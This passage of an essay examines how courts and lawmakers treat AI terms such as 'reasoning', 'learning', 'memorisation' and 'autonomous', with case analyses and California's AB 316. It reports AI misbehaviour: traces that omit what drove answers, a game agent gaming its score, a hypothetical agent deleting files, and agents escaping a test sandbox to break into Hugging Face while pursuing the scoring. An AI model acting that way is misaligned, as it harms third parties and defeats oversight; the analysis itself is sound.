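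*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to say "intermediate computations". In their own paper, they prefer "intermediate tokens", with "derivational trace" as a neutral alternative. The difference matters because "intermediate computations" implies that the text corresponds to the computations inside the model, and they see no good evidence that it does. "Tokens" avoids that implication, but few people outside the field know what it means.

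Kempt, a philosopher at RWTH Aachen University, and Lavie, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, defend the word "reasoning". They argue that a model that tries a path, finds a mistake in its own text and tries another is doing some of what people do when they reason, even if it lacks their understanding. They call this "simulated reasoning" and count it as a kind of reasoning. They also worry that people who think of these systems as "stochastic parrots" that only repeat patterns may underestimate the risks and ask for less regulation. Kempt and Lavie offer no data on this, and the experiments on wording and blame give little reason to expect a large effect in either direction.

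The two sides disagree less than it seems. Kempt and Lavie mainly defend a claim about what the systems can do, which the 2026 proofs support. Kambhampati and colleagues mainly attack a claim about what the trace shows, and they state that their main argument is not about whether the systems reason like humans. "Reasoning model" is therefore a fair name for the product, but "reasoning trace" is misleading if it suggests a record of how the system reached its answer.

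Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, that traces can help people monitor a system even if they do not fully match what happens inside it. If a trace mentions an improper influence, that is good reason to investigate, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence that there was no such influence.

### "Designed to think or act like a human"

The US Congress included thinking in a legal definition of AI before any company sold a reasoning model. Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, signed in August 2018, lists five kinds of system that count as AI. One is an artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", such as a neural network. Another is a system designed to act rationally, which achieves its goals using, among other means, "planning, reasoning, learning".

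The list resembles the scheme in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which sorts approaches to AI by whether they aim at thinking or acting, and at being human-like or rational. Both the scheme and the statute describe what researchers are trying to build. The words "designed to" refer to the designer's aim, and "or act" means that a system that only imitates people also qualifies. A government lawyer can therefore apply the definition without deciding whether a neural network thinks.

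The defence act's definition has spread beyond the military. The White House budget office adopted it in 2024 for its rules on how federal agencies use AI. The definition's human-like words widen the set of systems those rules cover, much as "infers" does in Europe, but they do not move responsibility from an agency to its software.

### When the law asks for reasons

Several laws require an organisation to explain a decision to the person it affects. An organisation that uses a reasoning model may be tempted to hand over the model's reasoning trace, since it looks like an explanation and takes no extra work to produce.

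Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer of the role an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for credit or hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. It will probably matter little before December 2027, when the postponed rules on these high-risk systems take effect.

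A reasoning trace cannot explain the system's role in a decision, because that depends on what people did with the output. A loan officer may have read the recommendation and looked into it, or may have approved 200 of them in an hour. Only the deployer's records can show which happened. The trace may also list some of the main elements of the decision but omit the most important one.

Suppose a lender uses a reasoning model to assess applications, and one file contains an earlier reviewer's note recommending refusal. The model recommends refusal, and its trace discusses the applicant's rent and two late payments but not the note. Without the note, it would have recommended approval. If traces for loan files mentioned such notes at the lowest rate Young found for exam questions, 35.5 percent, then about 645 of every 1,000 refusals that depended on a note would come with a trace that left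 it out. The real figure could be much higher or lower. An applicant who relied on such a trace could spend a year paying on time and be refused again because of the note.

American credit law is stricter than the wording of Article 86. Lenders must give the specific principal reasons for rejecting an applicant, and the official commentary on the rule requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that copied a model's reasoning trace into its rejection letter would break this rule whenever the trace left out the deciding factor.

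The EU's data protection law has moved in a similar direction. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that such customers can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A raw trace can run to pages for a simple problem, so it would fail on length alone. A short summary would be concise enough but might not accurately describe how the decision was made.

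The court also suggested a better method, telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Researchers do much the same when they plant hints, and a lender could do it by removing the reviewer's note and running the application again. This takes a little computing time and does not depend on the trace. It works best with a few obvious factors, since a long file contains thousands of things that could be removed, alone or in combination.

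Defenders of traces can reply that people are not reliable about their own reasons either. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people often misreport what influenced them. Yet courts accept the reasons officials give without investigating their mental processes. Often the law requires stated reasons that justify the decision and that a judge can review, and what first gave the official the idea matters little.

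This argument is strong where the law requires only a justification. An official who checks each step of a trace against the file, agrees with it and signs it has given reasons, regardless of who or what drafted them. The argument fails where the legal question is what actually influenced the outcome, as in credit law and often in discrimination law. A trace that never mentions an applicant's sex is poor evidence that sex made no difference. Young cites earlier experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which biased features of a prompt changed models' answers without appearing in their written steps.

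Traces may be more useful to plaintiffs than to the companies that keep them. Suppose that in a case like Walters's, the stored trace contained a note that the model could not open the court document, but the answer summarised the document anyway. Probably nobody at the company would have read the trace, so it would not prove that anyone there knew the summary was false. It would suggest that software could have caught the problem before the user saw the answer, which is relevant to negligence. Records of the system's actions, such as which database it queried and what came back, are better evidence. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish these records from the rest of the trace because they are communications with outside programs and so must be meaningful.

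### How often the word reaches the law

"Reasoning" is far rarer than "hallucination" as a legal term for what AI does. There seems to be no database of "reasoning" cases like Charlotin's, which covers more than 2,300 decisions involving hallucinations. One would be hard to compile because nearly every judgment uses the word for the judge's own arguments.

Where "reasoning" does appear, it is usually in a definition or a list, as in the 2019 defence act and recital 12 of the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice for the most powerful models lists "self-reasoning", a model's ability to reason about itself and its situation, among the capabilities providers should consider, and mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought as an emerging safety measure. Guidance tends to be more sceptical. In April 2025 the English judiciary advised judges against using public chatbots for legal analysis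 because they do not produce "convincing analysis or reasoning", and NIST warns about confabulated logic, in which false steps look like good ones. The English advice describes the chatbots of its time and will need revising.

Elon Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in a California court in February 2024, alleged that GPT-4 was better at reasoning than average humans. Musk wanted the court to treat GPT-4 as artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover such a system. He withdrew the suit that June, before any judge had ruled on the point. A finding that the software could reason would have cost OpenAI and Microsoft money, whereas critics of human-like language usually fear that it benefits AI companies.

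No regulator appears to have brought an advertising case over the word "reasoning" itself. The closest case is probably the Federal Trade Commission's action against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer". In September 2024 the agency, which polices American advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

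"Hallucination" probably comes up in court more often because it describes a failure, and failures harm people and lead to sanctions. "Reasoning" describes an ability, so a dispute arises only if someone pays for that ability and does not get it. If a customer sued over the claim that a model can reason, the defendant could now point to the Riemann hypothesis, although a proof by a company's strongest model is not evidence about the cheaper model the customer bought.

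A company takes a bigger risk if it promises users they can see how its product reached an answer. A regulator could test this claim about the trace cheaply with planted hints, since Young's validation run over all 10,276 cases cost less than $50. Palod's study would help show that the promise matters to buyers, because people who saw a trace were more likely to accept wrong answers. The company's best defence would be a notice next to the trace saying that the trace may leave out what determined the answer.

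## "Learning" and "memorisation" in copyright judgments

Several courts have had to consider what it means for a language model to learn, because developers train their models on books, articles and songs, often without permission. Anyone may read a novel and then write one influenced by it without paying the first author again. If training is learning in that sense, the author has little reason to complain, but she has much more if the trained model contains a copy of her novel.

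### What training does to a model's weights

A large model has billions of weights, the numbers that determine its output. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a case about Meta's Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how training sets these weights. The software takes a piece of text, removes a word, has the model predict it, and updates the model based on whether the prediction was right. It repeats this billions or trillions of times with different text.

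Suppose the model gives the missing word a probability of 2 percent. For every weight, the software works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made that word more likely, and moves the weight a little in that direction. The next piece of text may move it back. By the end of training, the weights mostly reflect what many texts have in common, such as grammar and which words tend to occur together.

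A text that appears many times in the training data moves the weights the same way each time. Dozens of websites may carry the lyrics of a popular song, and the model can end up giving those words probabilities close to 100 percent, which lets it reproduce the song. Researchers call this memorisation. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a note by the law firm CMS, uses "memorisation" for the storage of content in the model's parameters (its weights) and "regurgitation" for the reproduction of that content in the output.

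Memorisation comes in degrees. If a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99 percent, and the software picks tokens according to those probabilities, the output will match the passage word for word about 60 percent of the time. At 80 percent per token, it will match about once in 70,000 attempts. Somebody therefore has to decide how closely and how often the output must match the text before the model counts as having memorised it.

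### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

American copyright law allows "fair use" of a protected work without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. On the first factor they ask mainly whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose.

Three authors, including Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024 over the books used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use. IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs with Authors' Works 'Quintessentially Transformative'* (2025) quotes him comparing the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer".

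The authors themselves compared training Claude to using their books to teach a person to read and write, and argued that they should therefore be able to forbid it. Alsup replied, in a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), that copyright gives authors no power to forbid "training or learning as such", since people have always read books and gone on to write their own. On the first fair use factor, the analogy mostly served to answer a weak argument from the authors. Alsup could have found the training transformative without it, because a novel and a program that drafts emails serve different purposes.

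The analogy to human learning mattered more on the question of market harm. The authors warned that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup answered that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to an explosion of competing works, and that copyright law is not concerned with that kind of competition. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the comparison absurd, given the speed and scale at which AI produces text. The group represents rightholders, but scale is the analogy's obvious weakness.

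Alsup also relied on the fact that the authors did not claim Claude had given users copies of their books. He wrote that if its outputs had infringed, the authors "would have a different case".

Alsup accepted Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, but ruled against the company over books it had downloaded from pirate sites for a permanent central library. The learning analogy did not help Anthropic there, since readers too may have to pay for "getting their hands on a text in the first instance". When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused in August to put the case on hold, Alsup quoted a similar concession that Anthropic's lawyer had made at the hearing: "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose".

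Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, notes that Alsup did not rule on whether downloading a pirated book could be fair if the company used it only for training, though Alsup made his doubts clear. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's remarks about learning in this case.

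### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria decided a similar case in the same district. Thirteen authors, most of them well-known novelists, had sued Meta. The company had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found them hard to get and downloaded books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free copies regardless of copyright. It downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

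Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". He reasoned that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He considered market harm the most important factor and thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in most cases.

Yet Meta won. The authors had argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected both arguments. The authors also offered no evidence that Llama's output would dilute the market for their books. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an entry in the Office's index of fair use cases, records that Chhabria considered such indirect substitution "highly relevant". He limited the ruling to these thirteen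 authors.

Dilution may be hard to prove. A romance novelist might show that sales in her genre fell after AI-generated romances appeared. Meta would reply that a model trained on everyone's romances except hers would have done the same damage. If courts accept that reply in each author's separate case, every author will lose, even if all of them together have a good case.

Chhabria also rejected the learning analogy on the first factor, where doing so helped Meta. Law professors supporting the plaintiffs had argued that training a model on a book is like a person reading it, so Meta's purpose was the same as any reader's and not transformative. Chhabria replied that a model extracts statistical patterns by guessing missing words, which is not how people read, and that Meta had built a tool anyone could use to create new work, rather than giving a book to one student. The scale of the tool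 therefore helped Meta on the first factor, though in principle it could hurt Meta on the fourth.

The judge still used this vocabulary, although he would not base his reasoning on it. In describing the technology, he wrote that language models "learn to understand language", and he put quotation marks around "memory" but not around "learn". Evidently a judge can use the verb for convenience without treating the model like a human student.

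| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who likened training to a person reading | The authors | Law professors supporting the authors |
| The judge's response | Accepted it and used it against the authors | Rejected it |
| Purpose of the training | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta |
| Harm to the market | This kind of competition does not count | Could decide such cases, but there was no evidence |
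| Pirated copies | Keeping them in a library was infringement | Relevant but not decisive |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on this record |

Judges Alsup and Chhabria took opposite views of the analogy between a model and a child but reached the same result on training. MBHB's *Copywrong*, another law firm's comparison, identifies pirated copies and market harm as the differences between their rulings. The analogy mattered to market harm, and a future plaintiff with good sales data would do much better before Chhabria than before Alsup. The judges' underlying disagreement is about whether copyright protects authors from lawful competitors that a defendant created by copying their books, which the analogy doesn't resolve.

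The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, says AI companies often compare AI training to human teaching. The authors' side also made this comparison in these two cases, but it did not help them in either.

The US Copyright Office had rejected the argument in May 2025, a month before either ruling, in a pre-publication report on AI training. The report does not bind courts. The Office gave two reasons. First, learning does not excuse all copying even by people, since a student may not copy every book in the library to educate himself. Second, people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while developers train on exact copies and get a system that can produce work at superhuman speed and scale. The first reason seems stronger, because it holds even if a model learns exactly as people do.

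### London: a model that kept no copies

Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any of the training had happened in Britain. Its remaining claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

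Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that this model was not one because it had never stored Getty's photographs. She described the weights as the product of patterns and features learnt during training. The word "learnt" fitted a finding that favoured the developer, but was not the reason for it. Getty did not contend that the model stored its pictures, but argued that a model counts as an infringing copy if making it involved copying.

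Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* says the London ruling left key issues unresolved. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

### Munich: nine songs in the weights

A week after the London ruling, the Munich court that later ruled against Google over AI Overviews decided a case between OpenAI and GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The title of LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), uses the researchers' term, "Memorisierung". The full title translates roughly as "unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model".

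GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", using plain questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" For some tests they used custom versions of the chatbot with web search switched off. The lyrics it returned were recognisable but not perfect. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics.

The judges took their account of memorisation from computer science papers, starting with a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data from language models. They held that a model has memorised a text when its parameters contain the text itself, not just information about it. They thought comparing a long enough output with the original could establish this, provided the training data are known and the prompts are simple. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

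OpenAI replied that users can provoke such output. As an example, it had given the chatbot a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as naming another word for "without breath", working out six times six, and giving the surname of Germany's goalkeeper in 2014. Put together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs, two from each. The judges thought this supported GEMA, because it showed how much a user has to steer the chatbot if the words aren't already in the model. It was awkward for GEMA that the instructions for its custom chatbots described them as experts who know all lyrics and can reproduce them completely, and the judges could have made more of this.

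OpenAI also objected to the vocabulary, arguing that its models do not store or copy training data but reflect in their parameters what they have learned from the whole dataset. The judges replied that the description made no difference because the lyrics could be retrieved from the models. They compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards part of the recording, and to a kind of JPEG whose information is scattered through the file, both of which are copies in law.

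Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook training for copying. The comparison with MP3 has a weakness, because people make MP3 files to play the song back, whereas OpenAI did not want its models to recite lyrics. But copyright infringement does not generally depend on wanting a copy, and the judges used the lack of intention against OpenAI. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for patterns, unless the rightholder objects. The judges accepted that this exception covers the copies a developer makes to prepare training data. They held that it does not cover copies that remain in the model, because those serve no further analysis and, by OpenAI's own account, were accidental.

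OpenAI also could not rely on memorisation being hard to avoid. The judges noted that researchers have found no complete solution to memorisation or hallucination. They reasoned that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not permit training on copyrighted works at all, and developers need a licence. The Hangzhou judges had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about hallucination, excusing errors that remained after reasonable precautions.

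The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, disclose its related revenue and pay damages. It dismissed a separate claim over altered lyrics that the chatbot had attributed to the songwriters by name. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's higher regional court. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, mentions a related case before the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would bind the German courts.

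The London and Munich judgments do not flatly contradict each other. Smith considered a model that nobody accused of storing Getty's pictures, while the Munich judges had outputs that reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. If Getty had shown that simple prompts reproduced its photographs, Smith would have faced a different question.

### A German court applies American fair use

On July 31, 2026, LG München I (2026) ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, an American company whose program generates songs. Suno had extracted recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloading. When GEMA's staff gave the program a song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", they got music that resembled the original. They did this with "Rasputin" and five other songs.

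Suno wrote of "memorisation effects", and GEMA replied that no such term exists in the research. The judges kept "memorisation" but acknowledged that researchers define it differently depending on the model and the purpose of the study, with some requiring an identical match and others accepting a partial one. The program breaks music into fragments that lose detail by design, so the judges considered an exact match neither realistic nor necessary for music. This looser definition helps rightholders, and the judges could choose it because researchers had not agreed on one.

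GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for one song, and the program makes two recordings each time. If only one recording in 100 had resembled the original, GEMA would still have had about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. It submitted the most striking result for each song. This selection hardly weakens the evidence that the model had memorised a song, because a model doesn't reproduce a long melody by chance even once. But it means the evidence shows little about how often ordinary users would hear a recording that resembles the original.

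Since Suno had trained its model in the United States, the judges applied American law to the training and had to consider *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. They accepted that training a music model can be transformative in general. In both American cases, however, users had received little or nothing of the original books. Suno's program had produced recordings that were meant for listening, as the originals were, so the judges held that fair use did not cover the copying. An American court need not follow this, but the reasoning is close to Alsup's remark in *Bartz* that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

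In *Kadrey*, Meta had trained Llama not to repeat its training text, and even with prompts designed to extract it, Meta's expert could not get more than 50 tokens of any plaintiff's book. Judge Chhabria counted that in Meta's favour. In Munich, a filter that only blocks the output would not be enough, because the judges held that a copy can exist even if extracting it requires full access to the parameters. The law firm Osborne Clarke suggests that rightholders may therefore have gained a "dual enforcement lever", with one claim against the model and another against its output.

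### Why "memorisation" counted for more

The term "learning" compares AI training to human learning, and each judge could accept or reject that comparison. The term can also count against a company, as "continue to learn" does in the EU's new product liability rules.

Researchers had already published experiments on "memorisation" when the term reached the judges. GEMA could run a recognised kind of test, show the result and cite papers on what it meant. It also argued that Suno must have known of the problem since the 2021 study, much as plaintiffs in defamation cases cite developers' warnings about hallucination. The label probably mattered less than the tests. The judges said they were not concerned with what the process is called, and the tests would have produced the same lyrics if researchers had named it "retention".

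"Memorisation", like "learning", is a word for something people do, and taken literally it would favour the AI companies. A fan does not infringe copyright by knowing "Atemlos" by heart, and Alsup thought it wrong to make people pay each time they recall a book. But nobody can install a fan's memory on a server and offer it to millions of users, as companies can with a model. The comparison with human memory would not excuse a model's output either, because a singer who performs the song in public from memory normally needs a licence.

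## "Autonomous": the defence that the AI did it

A company that trains a model on unlicensed songs can hardly blame the model, because its own staff collected the lyrics. Companies are more tempted to blame the software when a product does something nobody there asked for. California law has barred that defence since January 2026. The legislators' main example was a Canadian dispute about an airline ticket.

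In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers because he needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount later. But the airline accepted such claims only before the flight, and it refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees.

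Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". Rivers wrote that "in effect" this treated the chatbot as a separate entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the passage. Rivers also noted that the airline had not explained the argument, which may just have been a stock phrase about staff that nobody had thought through for a chatbot. Many people nevertheless remember this as the case in which an airline claimed that its chatbot was a legal person. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, repeats a BBC report that attributes to the airline Rivers's description of the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

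Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. Moffatt still had to show carelessness, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The Hangzhou judges held that a chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind its developer. The two cases are easy to reconcile, since an airline knows its own refund policy and can check what its chatbot tells people about it.

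### AB 316, clause by clause

Assembly Bill 316, by the Assembly member Maggy Krell, is now California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It is short and has three parts.

Subdivision (a) repeats the definition of AI used in several other California laws, which relies on the word "infers". A broad definition helps plaintiffs here because it stops more defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A company could argue that its program is too simple to be AI, but it would then struggle to claim that the program had acted on its own.

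The ban in subdivision (b) applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. That covers the company that trained a model, the company that adapted it and the business that used it. It doesn't clearly cover a shop that resells the software unchanged. The section doesn't define harm, and the Assembly privacy committee expected the ban to apply in any civil action, whether it concerned a search engine or the most advanced models.

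In these cases the claim that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" is no defence, and the defendant "may not assert" it, so the defendant's lawyer may not put it to the jury at all. That could matter, given the evidence that people blame a machine more when a story makes it more human-like. The section does not define "autonomously". Since the definition of AI treats autonomy as a matter of degree, a plaintiff presumably doesn't have to show how autonomous the system was.

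Under subdivision (c), defendants may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". The drafting is a little odd, because an affirmative defence is normally one that the defendant has to prove, such as that the plaintiff sued too late. In a negligence case, the plaintiff usually has to prove causation and foreseeability. It is still clear enough that the defendant can contest both.

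### What the legislators were worried about

The Assembly committee's staff worried that AI systems can behave in ways their makers did not expect. One of their examples is a program that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was training to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. If a system like that hurts somebody, its maker may say that nobody chose the behaviour.

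No company seems to have escaped liability with this defence. The Assembly staff called it a "theoretical defense" that did not appear to have been used in California and would probably fail. In a footnote, they quote ChatGPT's answer that a defendant could not avoid liability by asserting that the AI had acted autonomously. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff found no example of the defence succeeding anywhere and cited only one attempt, by Air Canada.

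Although this argument loses in court, the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's two sponsors, justified a law against it by pointing to how slowly courts settle such questions. It wrote that courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner store. The institute also wrote that companies should not be able to blame the "intended autonomy" of their own machines. The word "intended" is apt, since a company that sells software because it works without supervision has chosen that lack of supervision and charges customers for it.

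Industry groups objected to the bill. Chamber of Progress complained that it specified what defendants may not argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs may sue. That is accurate but a weak objection, because ordinary negligence and product liability law already determine when plaintiffs may sue. TechNet feared that the bill would amount to strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error.

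TechNet's objection seems to have worked. By June 2025 it and the California Chamber of Commerce were telling the Senate that the bill might exclude evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The version that the Senate committee analysed had no clause protecting such evidence, but subdivision (c) now protects all three kinds.

The change weakened the bill somewhat. The Assembly's judiciary committee had predicted that companies would argue that their AI "acted unforeseeably", and described this as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". Under the final text, a defendant can make that argument, provided it offers evidence about what people could have foreseen and does not just blame the AI.

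### An agent that deletes a customer's files

Suppose a bookkeeping company uses an AI agent to archive its customers' old files every week. One night the agent deletes eight years of a dental practice's invoices, and reconstructing them costs $60,000. Nobody at the company told it to delete anything. The practice sues the company for negligence in California.

| What the company wants to argue | Can it? | Effect if it succeeds |
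| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deleted the files on its own | No | None |
| A disk failure had already destroyed the files | Yes, as causation | The practice loses |
| Nobody could have expected the agent to delete files | Yes, as foreseeability | The practice loses |
| The company tested and supervised the agent properly | Yes, because the practice must prove carelessness | The practice loses |
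| The practice had switched off its backups | Yes, as the practice's own fault | The award shrinks |
| The contract limits liability to a year's fees | Yes, as another defence | The award shrinks, perhaps to almost nothing |

The argument that the agent acted on its own and the argument that nobody could have expected the deletion rest on nearly the same facts, but the company has to support the second with evidence of what it knew. If it ran 3,000 test jobs before release without a deletion, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of thumb for zero errors. At about 100,000 jobs a year, that would mean about 100 deletions. The company would have needed 300,000 clean test jobs to show that it should expect no more than about one a year. A company that skipped the tests is in a worse position, because it never tried to find out how often deletions happen.

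The rule on shared fault also helps, because jurors should not be able to assign a share to the agent. Subdivision (c) refers to the fault of a "person or entity", and a program is neither. Jurors might still decide that the practice was 30 percent responsible because it had no backups, which would leave the company owing $42,000. In the experiments where participants divided 100 percent of the blame, by contrast, any share given to the machine could reduce the company's.

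A liability cap in the contract could matter more than any of this. If the practice pays $100 a month, a cap of one year's fees would cut the $42,000 to $1,200. Courts usually enforce such caps between businesses unless the conduct was much worse than careless, and section 1714.46 does not affect them.

Krell wrote that her bill "ensures that there is a legal entity held to account" when AI breaks the law, but the text does not ensure this. If the company was careful and the deletion really was unforeseeable, the dental practice bears its own loss, as it would if lightning had destroyed the server. Only strict liability would change that, and the Assembly committee's staff insisted that the bill did not impose it.

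### Two meanings of "agent"

Air Canada's lawyers used "agents" to mean people, but software companies now use the word for products. Engineers call a program an agent if it works toward a goal and picks its own steps, whereas in law an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. If an estate agent signs a lease within the landlord's instructions, the lease binds the landlord.

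Companies describe their AI agents as both independent and acting for the user. OpenAI's guide to building agents, quoted in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes them as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". "On your behalf" matches the legal idea of an agent, but "independently" fits less well, since the law holds principals responsible largely because they can control their agents.

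Treating a program as a legal agent would usually hurt the company that runs it. An airline is responsible for what its staff tell passengers at the check-in desk, so Air Canada would have lost even if Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was one of its "agents, servants, or representatives".

The company might benefit when the program does something outside its job. An employer generally has to pay if a delivery driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, but often not if she hits one while using the van for a weekend trip. The Assembly committee's staff, who use "agent" in both senses in the same document, asked whether owners of "rogue AI" would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties. In the bookkeeping example, the company would argue that the agent's job was to archive files, so the deletion was outside its duties.

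A judge would probably treat this as the banned argument in other words, but the section doesn't settle the question, and a lawyer could try to present it as one of the "other" defences. The problem doesn't arise with a tool such as a hedge trimmer, because the owner can't tell an injured neighbour that the trimmer exceeded its instructions.

California law already called some software an "agent" without making it a legal person. The state's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, passed in 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and allows such programs to form contracts that bind the people using them. A company whose purchasing software orders 500 chairs instead of 50 can't escape the contract just because no employee saw the order, although ordinary rules about mistakes may help it. The company is bound because it chose to do business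 through the program, not because the software is its agent in the way an employee is.

### One break-in, several descriptions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's lawsuit alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

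People described the event in quite different ways, and some of the descriptions leave out the company:

| Who described it | Wording | Who or what acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July 16 | An intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" | The software |
| OpenAI's spokesperson, November | "misaligned model activity" | The software, if anything |
| Associated Press | OpenAI's system hacked another company "on its own" | The software, with its owner named |
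| Iowa's attorney general | OpenAI "let its powerful tool infiltrate" other networks | OpenAI |
| California's complaint | "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" | OpenAI |

Hugging Face had a good reason not to name OpenAI, which did not reveal that its models were responsible until five days later, according to Zick's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*. Even after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", in a post quoted by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

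OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, used the term "misaligned" in a statement to the Associated Press, reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company is building a framework to identify when agents act in ways that do not match its instructions or goals. Engineers have good reason to track this, but calling a break-in "misaligned" presents OpenAI as the party whose wishes the software went against, like an employer whose driver took the van for the weekend. It made no difference to Hugging Face whether the agents were following OpenAI's wishes.

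KQED made the same point, saying the models were told to hack but not "to leave the building". This helps OpenAI if the question is whether it wanted the break-in, but not if it is whether a careful company would have expected trouble. That second question hurts OpenAI because its staff had asked the models to hack and had to contain the hacking.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face's own investigation suggested that they were trying to get the answers. Critics of human-like language might object to giving software a motive at all, but in this case the agents' goals are evidence about a human decision, because OpenAI's staff designed the test and its scoring.

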